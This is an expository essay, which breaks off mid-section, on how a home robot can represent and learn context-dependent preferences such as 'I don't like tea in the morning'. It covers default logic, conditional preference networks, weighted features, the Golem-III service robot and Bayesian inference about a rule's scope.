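# How a home robot can learn when a user's preference applies, allow for exceptions and follow changes of mind

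## What does "I don't like tea in the morning" tell a robot?

A home robot does chores in a private house, such as fetching, tidying, folding laundry and, at least in principle, making breakfast. To do these well, it has to act on what the people who live there prefer among the options open to it. People seldom write their preferences out. They mention them in remarks, many of which include a condition that limits when the preference applies, such as "in the morning" in "I don't like tea in the morning". A robot that hears this remark has to work out which drinks and hours it covers, what to do on an unusual morning, and how to interpret a request for tea at breakfast from the same person three weeks later.

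At the end of 2026, home robots manage simple chores some of the time. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, from Market Business News, reports that Figure's humanoid robots finished 56% of trials in which they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were new to them. NEO, a humanoid that 1X is selling on pre-order, starts out with cooking blocked, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. Makers also advertise memory. On its *NEO Home Robot* page, 1X advertises that NEO recalls earlier conversations and adapts its responses, and *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (苏, 2026) describes a robot dog from China Mobile that switches on the air conditioning to suit its owner's habits. Such a memory helps the tea drinker only if it stores "in the morning" together with "no tea".

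### What the remark leaves open

"Tea" might mean only the black tea in the cupboard, or every kind of tea, including mint and camomile. It might also mean something broader, such as caffeine or hot drinks. Coffee is a suitable replacement only if the user doesn't mind either of those in the morning. Orange juice is a safer choice because it has no caffeine and is served cold.

"Morning" is also unclear. By the clock it lasts until noon, but the user may mean before breakfast or the first half hour after waking, which are different times on a Sunday when she gets up at eleven. The context of a decision has many features, such as the hour, who is present and how the user feels, and several of them can occur together. On a working day it is early, she is sleepy, she has eaten nothing and she has a train to catch. Any of these could be the reason she doesn't want tea, and the robot can't tell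 which by watching a month of identical working days.

The robot also has to judge how strong the objection is. If the coffee has run out, tea is still better than nothing for a user who mildly dislikes it, but not for one whose doctor has told her not to take it with her morning tablets. The word "I" refers only to the speaker, though she may be the person who orders breakfast for the whole household. The robot must also guess how long the remark will hold, and the grammar offers a hint. Linguists distinguish predicates that normally hold of someone for long stretches, such as "loves Bob", from those that hold for short ones, such as "is sick". "Don't like" belongs to the first group, while "I don't want tea this morning" would suggest a shorter-lived preference. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* warns that the distinction is not hard and fast, and a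 user who feels queasy for a week may well say "I don't like tea in the morning" and mean only that week.

The user has not said whether tea is welcome at other times, such as the afternoon. Sentences with "if" raise the same problem, and the remark is easily rephrased as one: "If it is morning, I don't like tea." In 1971 the linguists Geis and Zwicky observed that "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars" invites the hearer to conclude that without mowing there will be no money. Von Fintel argued in *Conditional Strengthening* (2001) that this conclusion is too strong. A child who wants the five dollars but hates mowing could sensibly ask whether cleaning the garage would do instead. The child can rely only on the offer not being unconditional.

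If the user disliked tea at every hour, she could have said "I don't like tea", which is shorter and more informative. She added "in the morning", so she presumably doesn't mind tea at some other time. The robot can't infer from this sentence whether that time is four in the afternoon or ten at night.

How far people go beyond this weak conclusion seems to depend on the question the speaker was answering. Evcen, Bale and Barner, in *Conditional inference and access to alternatives*, showed videos to 98 people, in which a woman called Mary pressed three coloured buttons. Each button played an animal sound that only she could hear, through headphones. Somebody then put a question to Mary, and she always gave the same answer: if you press the blue button, it will play a dog barking. The viewers had to say whether the orange button would bark too. When the question had been which of the buttons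 would play a dog sound, 65% of the responses were "no" and the rest "can't tell". When it had been what would happen if someone pressed the blue button, only 22% were "no", and after a neutral question 29%. (The analysis left out the few who answered "yes".)

If a user says "I don't like tea in the morning" in reply to "When should I not bring you tea?", she has come close to listing all the times she doesn't want tea, so the robot has fair grounds for offering her a cup at four in the afternoon. If she was answering "Shall I bring tea tomorrow morning?", the robot has much weaker grounds for offering it. An unprompted remark is probably closest to the neutral case.

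The experiments disagree, however. Cariani and Rips, whose work Evcen and colleagues review, ran seven experiments with everyday stories, such as one about a student who may have done well on a test, and found that the question made no difference. They acknowledged that this may be because anyone can think of other ways to do well on a test. Tastes in tea seem more like the test than like the three buttons, so the effect may well be weaker at home. The effect also depends on what the speaker knows. In a further experiment, Mary sometimes tried only two of the three buttons, and viewers were then less likely to conclude that only the button she named would play a dog barking. Similarly, a user presumably knows whether she likes tea at four but may never have thought about tea at ten at night.

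### Why one cup of tea does not refute the remark

Suppose the user has a cold one Tuesday and gladly drinks tea at eight. Nobody would accuse her of having spoken falsely. Her remark works like the sentences that linguists call generics ("tigers are striped") and habituals ("Mary smokes after work"), which stay true in spite of the odd albino tiger or smoke-free evening. On the usual analysis, such a sentence has an unspoken operator, written *Gen*, and two further parts: the first picks out the cases and the second gives what generally holds in them. The tea remark comes out roughly as

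> *Gen* s [s is a morning occasion for a drink] [the user would rather not have tea in s]

"Never serve tea before noon" has a different operator, and it is an order about serving where the other was a report of taste:

> *All* s [s falls before noon] [the robot serves no tea in s]

A single cup at ten to twelve breaks the second rule. It leaves the first standing.

Generics don't convey frequencies, so the robot shouldn't turn *Gen* into a number and assume, say, that the user refuses tea on nine mornings in ten. In examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although about one tick in a hundred does, and they reject "humans are right-handed" although more than ninety in a hundred are.

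In one family of theories, generics describe what normally happens and support conclusions that new information can undo. If dogs have four legs and Fido is a dog, then Fido presumably has four legs. If we then learn that Fido lost a leg in an accident, we should drop that conclusion but keep both premises. These theories have difficulty explaining "sharks attack swimmers", since normal sharks don't, but they easily explain the tea remark. If it is morning, the user presumably doesn't want tea, unless something makes that morning unusual.

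A rule that works this way is a default, which means it applies unless something more specific or more important overrides it. An exception is a recurring kind of context, such as mornings when the user has a cold, in which the default does not apply, although it still applies elsewhere.

### Too broad and too narrow

Many robots in this field use a language model, a program trained on text that can read, write and reason in ordinary language, to interpret users and choose actions. Such a robot typically saves what each user tells it as short notes. When a user makes a new request, the robot searches that user's notes for relevant ones and gives them to the model with the request and a description of the scene. The agent in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) works this way.

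The wording of the note therefore matters, because it sets the rule's scope, which is the full set of situations and options the rule covers. Suppose the robot writes "no English Breakfast tea before 9 a.m." On Saturday the user wakes late, and the robot brings her a cup of Earl Grey at 9:30. The rule was too narrow in both the time and the kind of tea it covered. If the robot writes "no tea at breakfast" instead, the rule is too broad, because her husband, who always drinks tea at breakfast, now gets coffee.

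The robot faces the same choice each time it receives a correction, which is what the user says or does after the robot has acted wrongly. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that sets a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table. The person says, "Not there." They may object to the glass being near the laptop or near the edge, and the correction fits both rules. If the person then moves the laptop to the middle of the table, the old spot becomes acceptable under the first rule but is still wrong under the second. If the robot reads the correction too narrowly, it will repeat its mistake in the next scene, and if it reads it too broadly, it will rule out places that would have been fine. "Morning" is ambiguous in the same way, because the user may object to tea at that hour or to tea on an empty stomach.

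A rule that is too broad is harder to notice than one that is too narrow. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the robot normally gets feedback only when it acts, and the same is probably true in a kitchen. The user complains when a narrow rule leads the robot to bring her unwanted tea, but when a broad rule stops it from bringing tea she wants, there is no cup to prompt a complaint, and she may simply make her own. Rules that are too broad are therefore likely to last longer. The robot can uncover such a rule by asking the user a clarification question before it acts, though this interrupts her.

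### One request for tea, four explanations

Three weeks after saying "I don't like tea in the morning," the user asks for tea at half past seven on a Thursday. The robot should bring it, unless the earlier remark was a ban with a serious reason behind it. It is unclear whether the robot should also bring tea on Friday morning.

She may have wanted something different that day. That would be a one-off request, which departs from the rule on a single occasion and has no bearing on later ones. Or she may have a cold and want tea whenever she has one, which would be an exception. Or she may have come to like tea at breakfast since she made the remark. That would be a change of mind, a lasting change in what she wants in a context the rule already covered. The robot's note would then be a stale preference, one that is still stored although the user no longer holds it.

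The fourth possibility is that her preference hasn't changed, but the robot's rule was wrong from the start. Perhaps she meant that she doesn't like tea on an empty stomach, the robot recorded "morning", and today she has already eaten.

| Explanation | Friday's breakfast | The note "no tea in the morning" |
|---|---|---|
| One-off request | No tea | Leave it alone |
| Exception | Tea only if she still has the cold | Keep it and add the exception |
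| Change of mind | Tea | Replace it |
| Mistake in the original rule | Tea if she has eaten, none if she hasn't | Rewrite its condition |

A preference that depends on context and one that has changed can look the same to a robot. Liang and colleagues give the example of an invented user, Kate. On the first day, the agent asks which drink she likes, and she answers Coke. On the second, she is sleepy and the agent brings Coke, but she corrects it, saying "I prefer tea when I am sleepy." On the third, the agent brings tea, in line with its notes, but she now prefers coffee. Her preference depended on context on the second day and had changed by the third, but both times the agent followed its notes and brought the wrong drink. The agent has to tell the two cases apart by what Kate says. If she had said only "tea, please" on the second day, it could not have known whether her sleepiness mattered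 or she had gone off Coke for good.

Kate's second day also shows that an exception can be hard to tell from a mistake. We could say that Coke is her default and sleepiness an exception, or just as well that the agent wrote its first note too generally, since she never claimed to want Coke at all times. The difference affects when the robot can rely on its note. If the tea drinker's cold is an exception, the note still holds on ordinary days. But if the note should have been about an empty stomach, it was also wrong on any ordinary morning when she had eaten early and would have liked tea.

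A wrong guess either way inconveniences the user. A robot that mistakes a change of mind for a one-off request keeps serving coffee, so the user has to ask for tea every morning. If it treats a one-off request as a change of mind, it serves her tea on Friday that she doesn't want. If it has also overwritten the old note, she has to explain again that she doesn't like tea in the morning.

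## How can a rule that has exceptions be written down?

The simplest way to store the tea remark is as a strict rule: if it is morning, the user doesn't want tea. Suppose she wakes up with a sore throat on Tuesday and wants tea. The robot has a rule and two facts (it is morning, and she wants tea) that can't all be true. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the robot has to give up either the rule or the fact that she wants tea.

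If the exception is written into the condition, as in "if it is morning and she has no sore throat, she doesn't want tea", the robot can't use the rule until it has established that her throat is fine. Antoniou's *A Tutorial on Default Logics* illustrates this problem with German football. Organisers assume that a match will take place unless there is snow in the stadium. If they had to prove in advance that there would be no snow, they could never schedule a match in winter. Similarly, the robot would have to ask about the user's throat and every other exception it had stored each morning before making coffee. It would do better to assume that her throat is fine until it learns otherwise.

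### The tea remark as a default

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, proposed a logic that permits such assumptions, and the journal version followed in 1980. A default in this logic has three parts: a prerequisite, which the robot must know to be true; a justification, which it must be able to assume without contradicting anything it has concluded; and a consequent, which it may then conclude. Written in that order, the tea remark becomes

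> (D1) morning : no tea / no tea

where "no tea" is short for "she doesn't want tea". If the robot knows that it is morning, and nothing it knows rules out that she doesn't want tea, it may conclude that she doesn't. The justification and the consequent are the same here, as they are in most everyday defaults.

On an ordinary Monday, the robot has only the information that it is morning, so it applies D1 and makes coffee. If she then says that she wants tea today, the robot can no longer assume that she doesn't. It drops its conclusion but keeps D1 for Wednesday, as with Fido's missing leg. Logicians call this reasoning nonmonotonic, because a new fact can remove an old conclusion.

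Some rules shouldn't allow exceptions. In Antoniou's account, a default theory contains facts as well as defaults, and the facts can include strict rules. If the user's doctor has forbidden tea with her morning tablets, the robot can store the ban as a strict rule about what it may serve, and no default about her tastes will override it.

Now suppose she adds, "When I have a sore throat in the morning, I do want tea."

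> (D2) morning and sore throat : tea / tea

On Tuesday the robot knows that it is morning and that her throat is sore, so the prerequisites of both defaults hold. If it applies D1 first, it concludes that she doesn't want tea. It can then no longer assume that she does, so it can't apply D2. If it applies D2 first, it concludes that she wants tea and can't apply D1. Either way, it ends with a consistent set of conclusions that the defaults can't extend any further. Such a set is called an extension. This theory has two extensions, one with tea and one without, and the logic alone gives the robot no reason to choose the one with tea.

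### Letting the more specific rule win

When a general rule conflicts with its exception, people rarely notice the difficulty because they let the more specific rule win. The textbook example is that birds fly, penguins are birds, and penguins don't fly. Delgrande and Schaub, in *Compiling Specificity into Approaches to Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, point out that copying these rules directly into default logic produces two extensions (sets of conclusions), one in which the penguin flies and one in which it doesn't. Whoever writes the rules has to give the more specific one priority by hand.

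One way to do that is to rewrite the general rule. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, observed that defaults which look fine one at a time can interact to give anomalous conclusions, and that some of them then need a different form. For the tea drinker, D1 would become

> (D1′) morning : no tea and no sore throat / no tea

This resembles the repair that failed earlier, but the sore throat has moved from the prerequisite to the justification. The robot no longer has to establish that her throat is fine, as long as it has no information that her throat is sore. On Tuesday it does have that information, so D1′ doesn't apply and the robot follows D2. The drawback is that every new exception requires an edit to the old rule. Reiter and Criscuolo also warn that theories with such rewritten defaults are considerably more complex and may have no extension,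 in which case the robot has no acceptable set of conclusions to act on.

Delgrande and Schaub automate the rewriting. Their program first finds which of two clashing rules is more specific, using a test from System Z, an earlier method of ranking defaults. For each rule, the program looks for a possible situation in which the rule's condition and conclusion both hold and no other rule is broken. A morning with no sore throat and no tea is such a situation for D1. D2 has none, because tea on a sore-throat morning always breaks D1, so D2 is the more specific rule. The program runs this test only within small sets of clashing rules, because ranking all the rules at once can create priorities that nobody intended.

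The result depends heavily on wording. Suppose the user had said, "I like tea when I have a sore throat", and the robot had stored a rule that doesn't mention mornings. An afternoon with a sore throat and a cup of tea breaks neither rule, so the two are equally specific. On Tuesday morning the robot again has two extensions. A person would probably bring her the tea anyway, perhaps because a sore throat is a stronger reason for wanting tea than the time of day is for not wanting it. That judgment depends on knowledge about sore throats, which the robot can't get from the form of the rules.

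An exception should also cancel only what it has to. Penguins don't fly but they still have wings, and in some logics of defaults it doesn't follow that they have wings. If the user likes her morning drink in the big blue mug, she presumably still wants that mug when the drink is tea.

### A guest and a sore throat on the same morning

Suppose the user has told the robot about two exceptions to her rule of no tea in the morning. When she has a sore throat she wants tea, and when she has a guest she wants whatever the guest is having. On Saturday she has a sore throat, and her sister, who drinks coffee, has stayed the night. Both exceptions are more specific than the rule, but neither is more specific than the other. Delgrande and Schaub say that in such cases there is no reason to apply one rule over the other.

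The user can break the tie herself by ranking the two rules. In a version of default logic by Brewka that Antoniou describes, she can put the sore-throat rule above the guest rule without ranking her drink rules against her laundry rules, which never compete. In a further version, the priority can itself be a default, such as "if I have to give a talk that day, the sore throat comes first". This is flexible, but if one default gives priority to a second and the second gives priority to the first, the theory has no extension.

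Lawyers often let a newer law override an older one, which Antoniou gives as an example of a priority that can't be derived from specificity. The robot could also follow whichever rule the user stated last. This makes sense when the later remark replaces the earlier one, but less so here, since she may have mentioned guests after sore throats only because a guest came later.

The robot could also consider how bad each possible mistake would be. Antoniou gives the presumption of innocence as an example of a default that people adopt because the opposite assumption could be disastrous, even when it isn't the more likely one. Neither mistake would be serious on Saturday, but coffee might irritate her throat, while tea would at worst mean she drinks something different from everyone else at breakfast, so tea seems the better guess. If she corrects the robot, it can store a third rule for mornings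 with both a guest and a sore throat, which is more specific than the other two.

### One row for every context

A different approach is to write down how the user ranks the options in each context. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) presents a notation for this, called the conditional preference network. For each thing the user has preferences about, such as the drink, she names whatever can affect those preferences, such as the time of day. She then ranks the options for every combination of those circumstances.

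| Time of day | Drinks, best first |
|---|---|
| Morning | coffee, juice, tea, nothing |
| Afternoon | tea, coffee, juice, nothing |

The table also records whether she prefers tea to nothing. Someone who can't stand tea in the morning would rank "nothing" above it.

Each ranking holds only if all else is equal. Boutilier and colleagues explain this with an anecdote from the philosopher Hansson, who remarked to his wife, when they were choosing a living-room table, that a round one is better than a square one. He was comparing tables that are otherwise much alike in height, wood, price and so on, and didn't mean that every round table is better than every square one. Likewise, the first row of the drinks table doesn't commit the user to preferring stale, lukewarm coffee to a fresh pot of tea.

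This makes the statements safe to accept but also weak. Suppose she prefers coffee to tea in the morning and would rather have her drink before her shower than after it. Coffee before the shower is best and tea after it is worst. But if the coffee machine is slow, the robot may have to choose between tea before the shower and coffee after it, and the two statements don't settle which she would rather have.

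The table's size is a bigger problem. Each yes/no condition doubles the number of rows, so the table needs four rows if a sore throat also matters and eight if guests matter too. With five more conditions (whether she has eaten, is working that day, slept badly or has taken her tablets, and whether it is hot outside), it needs 2⁸ = 256 rows, each with its own ranking of the drinks. Most of these rankings would be repeats. With defaults, she could express the same preferences in a handful of rules, one for each circumstance that changes what she wants.

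In return, a full table has no gaps. The morning with a guest and a sore throat has its own row, so the tie can't arise, but somebody has to fill in that row. Boutilier and colleagues also discuss tables with missing entries, which seem more realistic for a home, since nobody will give a robot 256 rankings.

Computing time is a lesser worry. The 2009 paper *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* notes that some questions about a network without loops, such as finding the best outcome, take time proportional to the network's size. Others, such as deciding whether one given outcome beats another, are NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast on every large network. A table about breakfast drinks is small enough that the robot should be able to answer both kinds of question quickly.

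### Scores, and features that matter more on some days

Trade-offs are easier to express if the robot scores each option. To score a drink, it describes the drink by a few features, multiplies each feature by a weight that represents how much the user cares about it, and adds up the results. The score also has to depend on the context. The robot could learn a new set of weights for every context, but that brings back the problem of the 256 rows.

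*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) proposes a more compact way. It argues that a change of context often doesn't change a person's underlying preference, only how much a feature matters. For example, a person with a robot arm working near a stove always cares about safety, but the arm's distance from the stove is irrelevant when the stove is off and important when it is hot. So the robot first adjusts each feature to the context, to get what the paper calls a calibrated feature, and then applies weights that stay the same in every context.

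As an example with invented numbers, suppose the user's enjoyment is 0.7 for tea and 0.5 for milky coffee, and the harshness on her stomach is 0.6 for tea and 0.2 for coffee. A drink's score is its enjoyment minus its harshness. Before breakfast, tea scores 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 and coffee scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the robot makes coffee. Once she has eaten, harshness hardly matters, so its calibrated value is close to zero for both drinks. Her weights haven't changed, but tea now scores about 0.7 and coffee about 0.5, so the robot makes tea.

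To learn the adjustment, the robot shows the user two situations and asks which is better in terms of a single feature, such as distance from the stove. She can also say they are equal, which shows where the feature doesn't matter. When the stove is off, for example, two steps away is as good as ten. A small neural network for each feature then learns values that make her answers likely. After that, the robot asks which of two situations she prefers overall, and learns the weights from those answers.

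Forsey-Smerek and colleagues first tested the method in simulation, with simulated users and an arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil over a table. They measured how often the learned scores ranked two situations correctly, and compared the method with one that learns a shared representation from several tasks without separating context from preference. In the most favourable case, the arm carried a block and the stove's heat affected only one feature. After five preference questions, calibrated features ranked 80.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 65.3% for the best competing method. When context affected all three features, the lead after five questions was only 3.9 to 9.3 percentage points.

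The simulated users' preferences were weighted sums of calibrated features. The results therefore show that a robot learns faster with this method if people's preferences have that structure, but not that real people's preferences have it. The structure is plausible for some preferences. The tea drinker, for example, may always like soothing drinks but care more about that when her throat hurts. It is harder to find a constant preference behind one of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, in which a diner wants white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup.

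Twelve people then taught the method their own preferences about how far a robot hand holding a utensil should stay from a person and from a stove. They answered 100 questions for each and rated the results on a scale from 4 to 28. The average rating was 12.3 for the unadjusted features, 19.4 after 25 questions, 22.3 after 50 and 22.7 after 100, so the second 50 questions added little.

Before answering any questions, the participants also wrote a sentence or two about what they wanted. Seven of the twelve gave much the same rule for the stove, that the robot should stay further away the hotter it is. The other five each wanted something different. One of them wrote the general rule and added "except when there's a spatula in hand", which puts a default and its exception in one line. The display for inspecting the finished models varied only the stove's heat for this feature, so that person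 could not see directly whether a hundred answers had taught the robot about the spatula.

### Golem-III and the noodles

Golem-III, a service robot at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, stores preferences as conditional defaults, each with a number attached (Torres, Hernández and colleagues, 2019, *Reasoning with preferences in service robots*). The robot needs the numbers for cases like the guest and the sore throat. Suppose a tired user is normally in the living room and a hungry one in the kitchen. When the user is both, the robot can't deliver a drink to two rooms. Specificity doesn't settle which room to choose, so the robot follows the default with the lower number.

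The robot does use specificity, but only between levels of a hierarchy, so that what it knows about one individual overrides what it knows about people in general. Both tea rules concern the same user. Golem-III would therefore need numbers even for the easy case:

> morning → coffee, 3
> morning and guest → coffee, 2
> morning and sore throat → tea, 1

*Deliberative and Conceptual Inference in Service Robots* (Pineda, Hernández and colleagues, 2020) gives a complete dialogue with a user called Luis. The robot asks Luis whether he prefers malz, a malt drink, or coke, and then whether he prefers noodles or biscuits. He chooses malz and noodles and leaves for work. In the evening he tells the robot that he has had a bad day and asks for "something to drink and biscuits". The robot chooses malz as the drink because it is his favourite. It then reminds him that he likes noodles better and asks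 whether it should really bring biscuits. Luis says that noodles are fine.

The robot then has to find the noodles and, later, Luis. It checks the food shelf first and then the snack shelf, following the order of its numbers, and finds the noodles on the snack shelf. To find Luis, it chains two defaults: a bad day makes him tired (1), and when he is tired and back from work he is in the living room (1). A third default puts him in the dining room if he has asked for food (2). The living room has the lower number, so the robot goes there and finds him. After handing over the food, it asks whether it should now expect noodles on the snack shelf, and changes its record when he says yes. It has also noticed a misplaced coke. It runs a default backwards to work out that Luis's child probably put it there, and tells Luis.

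The exchange about the biscuits matters most for the tea drinker. Luis had said he liked noodles best, and the robot stored this without any condition. Perhaps he wants biscuits after a bad day, which would be an exception. If he had insisted on them, the robot would have brought them. But in the procedure that Pineda and colleagues describe, his answer goes only into the list of things to fetch, so the robot would raise the same objection after his next bad day. Its defaults could include "after a bad day, biscuits", but the procedure has no step that turns his answer into such a rule.

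The numbers also set how the user's request ranks against other considerations. In the scenario that Torres and colleagues describe, the robot gives first priority to the item closest to its best-by date, second to the healthiest item and third to what the user asked for. So when a user called Susan asks for a coke, the robot suggests malz because it is healthier, and she agrees. The robot leaves the final choice to her, but a user may still be surprised that her request ranks below best-by dates.

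Filling in the preferences takes effort as well. The robot ranks a set of drinks by asking about them two at a time, which makes 45 pairs for ten drinks. Both papers report demonstrations but don't measure how often the robot chooses well.

### Would plain English do?

The participants in the stove study stated their rules in a sentence or two, then spent about ten minutes teaching the robot the same rules by answering questions. A robot with a language model could have stored those sentences instead, as Liang and colleagues' agent stores its notes.

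| Notation | What it expresses well | What a program can check | What it offers a user who asks why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults with priorities | A general rule with a few exceptions | Which rules clash, and whether a priority settles it | The rule that applied and the one it overrode |
| Conditional preference network | Rankings that change with the context | Whether every combination has a row | The row for this morning |
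| Weighted features | Trade-offs and matters of degree | How well the scores predict her choices | The feature that tipped the balance, and some numbers |
| Plain English | Nearly anything she can say, including her reasons | Little, unless a language model interprets it | Her own words |

English is the easiest of these for the user to correct. If the robot reads out "no tea in the morning unless she has a sore throat", she can tell at once whether it is right. Few users could do that with D1′. Antoniou mentions a survey at the University of Toronto in which students ranked default logic, as originally presented, the second most difficult of several similar formalisms.

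Writing the rules in English also lets a language model use background knowledge about throats, guests and tea, which the specificity test lacked in the Saturday morning case. The model would probably bring the tea, but it might choose differently the following week if the notes were in a different order, and it might not report that two of them conflicted. A program that works with defaults finds both extensions every time, so it can report the conflict even when it can't resolve it.

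The robot could combine the user's own words with a formal rule. Each record would hold her sentence for her to read, the condition and priority for a program to check, and the rule's scope and status. A language model would have to translate her sentence into the formal rule, and a mistake there would be easy to miss because she would still see the correct sentence while the robot followed the wrong rule. It would be safer to translate the stored rule back into English and read her that version instead.

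## How far should one statement or correction reach?

Whatever notation the robot uses for rules, it has to work out which rule the user meant. The tea remark could be about caffeine or hot drinks, or she might dislike tea at any hour and have mentioned the morning only because the robot was holding a teapot at the time. The robot doesn't have to pick one rule straight away. It can give each a probability and adjust the probabilities as she accepts some drinks and refuses others.

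### Four rules and a cup of coffee

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.4 for "no tea in the morning", 0.3 for "no caffeine in the morning", 0.2 for "no hot drinks in the morning" and 0.1 for "no tea at any hour". These starting values are called priors. The next morning the robot offers coffee, and the user accepts it.

Coffee is hot and contains caffeine, so her acceptance is evidence against both the caffeine rule and the hot-drinks rule. It doesn't refute them, since she may have been half asleep or just polite. Suppose 5% of her verdicts mislead in this way. Her acceptance then has a probability of 0.95 under a rule that allows coffee and 0.05 under one that doesn't. To apply Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies each rule's prior by the probability of her acceptance under that rule, then divides by the sum of these products. The results, called posteriors, again add up to 1.

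| Candidate rule | Prior | Probability of accepting coffee | Product | Posterior | Afternoon tea? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tea in the morning | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.380 | 0.76 | Fine |
| No caffeine in the morning | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.03 | Fine |
| No hot drinks in the morning | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.02 | Fine |
| No tea at any hour | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.19 | Unwelcome |

To decide whether tea is acceptable at four in the afternoon, the robot adds the posterior probabilities of all the rules that allow it: 0.76 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.81. It can do the same for any other drink. Only the caffeine rule allows decaffeinated tea at breakfast, so the probability that it is acceptable is 0.03.

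Before she accepted coffee at breakfast, the probability that she would be happy with tea at four was 0.9. Her acceptance slightly lowered that probability, as it should. It counted against caffeine and heat as explanations of her remark, and under either explanation she would have been happy with tea later in the day. A dislike of tea itself therefore became more likely.

If the robot now offers tea at four and she refuses, the probability of "no tea at any hour" rises from 0.19 to 0.82. If she accepts, it falls to 0.01. One afternoon offer would resolve most of the uncertainty, but whether the robot should make it or ask first depends on how bad a mistake or an interruption would be for her.

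The 5% allowance also lets the robot recover from a misleading verdict. If she refuses coffee the next day, the four probabilities return exactly to their starting values. A robot that treated every verdict as certain would have permanently ruled out the caffeine rule after the first cup.

The allowance doesn't help if the true rule is missing from the list. For example, she might avoid tea because she can't drink it on an empty stomach. The robot would still divide its confidence among its four rules, and it could become very sure of a wrong one.

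### Where the priors come from

The prior for "no tea at any hour" is low because a user who meant that could have left out "in the morning". The other three numbers are only illustrative, and a real robot would need some basis for them.

A rule's starting probability, or prior, can depend on how complicated the rule is. In *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) treat rules as expressions in a small logical language with a grammar. In this kind of approach, a rule's prior is the probability of producing it by making random choices in the grammar, so rules with more parts usually have lower priors. The model's predictions agreed well with how people generalised in several well-known experiments. Under such a prior, "no tea in the morning" starts with a higher probability than "no tea in the morning, except Assam on Wednesdays", although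 both fit the user's remark.

Experience can also show a learner how far to generalize from one example. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Learning Overhypotheses*, use an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. You empty several bags of marbles, and each holds either all black or all white marbles. You then draw one black marble from a new bag and conclude that the rest are black too. You could not conclude this from that marble alone, but the earlier bags taught you how uniform such bags are, and you use that knowledge as a prior for the new one.

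People do the same in less tidy cases. Nisbett and colleagues asked people to imagine meeting one member of an island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. People concluded that most of the tribe was brown-skinned but gave a much lower estimate for obesity, because they expected body weight to vary within a tribe. Kemp and colleagues reproduce this result with their model.

For the robot, the user's past dislikes would correspond to the bags. If she has turned out to dislike all fish, all blue cheeses and all fizzy drinks, the robot has reason to give her next dislike a broad scope initially, whereas it should start with a narrow one if she has objected to one brand of yoghurt and one particular mug. The model also predicts that, for a fixed total number of examples, two examples from each of many categories teach more about uniformity than many examples from a few. If that carries over,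 the robot would learn more about the usual scope of her remarks from a few verdicts on each of ten preferences than from a month of verdicts on breakfast. But one user may take a long time to reveal ten preferences. The manufacturer could pool data from many homes, but the prior would then describe the average customer.

A language model can also supply priors, since training on large amounts of text has taught it what people usually mean. Several of the robots described below rely on such priors.

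### Why narrow rules gain when every example fits them

The coffee was informative because some of the rules covered it and others didn't. Often, though, the user's examples fit all the rules. Suppose she stands at the cupboard and names three drinks she doesn't want in the morning: English Breakfast, Earl Grey and Darjeeling. Both "no tea" and "no hot drinks" fit all three. But if she had meant all hot drinks, naming only teas would be a strange coincidence.

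Suppose the cupboard holds five teas and five other hot drinks, and she picks her examples at random and independently from the drinks her rule covers. The probability of her three picks is (1/5)³, or 1 in 125, under "no tea" and (1/10)³, or 1 in 1,000, under "no hot drinks". The examples therefore favour the narrow rule by 8 to 1. The priors of 0.4 and 0.2 already favoured it by 2 to 1, so the odds are now 16 to 1. In general, a rule that covers *k* things gives *n* such examples a probability of (1/*k*)ⁿ, so a narrow rule's advantage over a broader one grows exponentially with the number of examples. Psychologists call this the size principle.

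This inference applies only if the user chose the examples. Suppose the robot happened to offer three teas on three mornings, and the user refused each one. The three refusals are equally likely under both rules, so the odds are still 2 to 1, and the robot would have to offer cocoa to learn more. A home robot gets both examples that the user volunteers and reactions to what it brought. If it treats the two alike, it will grow confident in a narrow rule just because it usually brings tea.

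The size principle can also favor rules that are too narrow. The rule "no English Breakfast, Earl Grey or Darjeeling in the morning" covers only three drinks, so it gives her examples a probability of 1 in 27, more than four times their probability under "no tea". The robot will favor such lists unless it assigns them a low prior probability.

Language models seem to commit to a rule sooner than people do. In the number game, players see a few numbers that follow a hidden rule and judge which others belong with them. *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine thinking, gives the example 15, 39, 35. Only two of 11 participants thought that 41 was likely to come next, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each judged it likely in all ten runs, because all the numbers are odd. People apparently also considered that the numbers were all in the teens and thirties. The example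 isn't typical, because it comes from a set chosen for extreme disagreement. But *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) similarly reports that language models relied more on mathematical rules than people did, and that a Bayesian model matched people better than the language models did. If a robot asks a language model for "the rule" behind three refused teas, it may get one answer when it should still be considering several.

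### "Not there"

Zhang and colleagues built CRAFT, the system from the glass-and-laptop example, to study this problem when the robot gets verdicts without reasons. In that example, the rule about the laptop and the rule about the table's edge both predicted the objection, so the objection didn't change the odds between them. All the evidence comes from simulations in which a program generated the sites and their hidden rules, and simulated users always gave correct verdicts.

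CRAFT records whether a movement succeeded separately from whether the choice was acceptable. Otherwise, a robot that dropped a glass on the way to the table could wrongly learn that glasses don't belong there.

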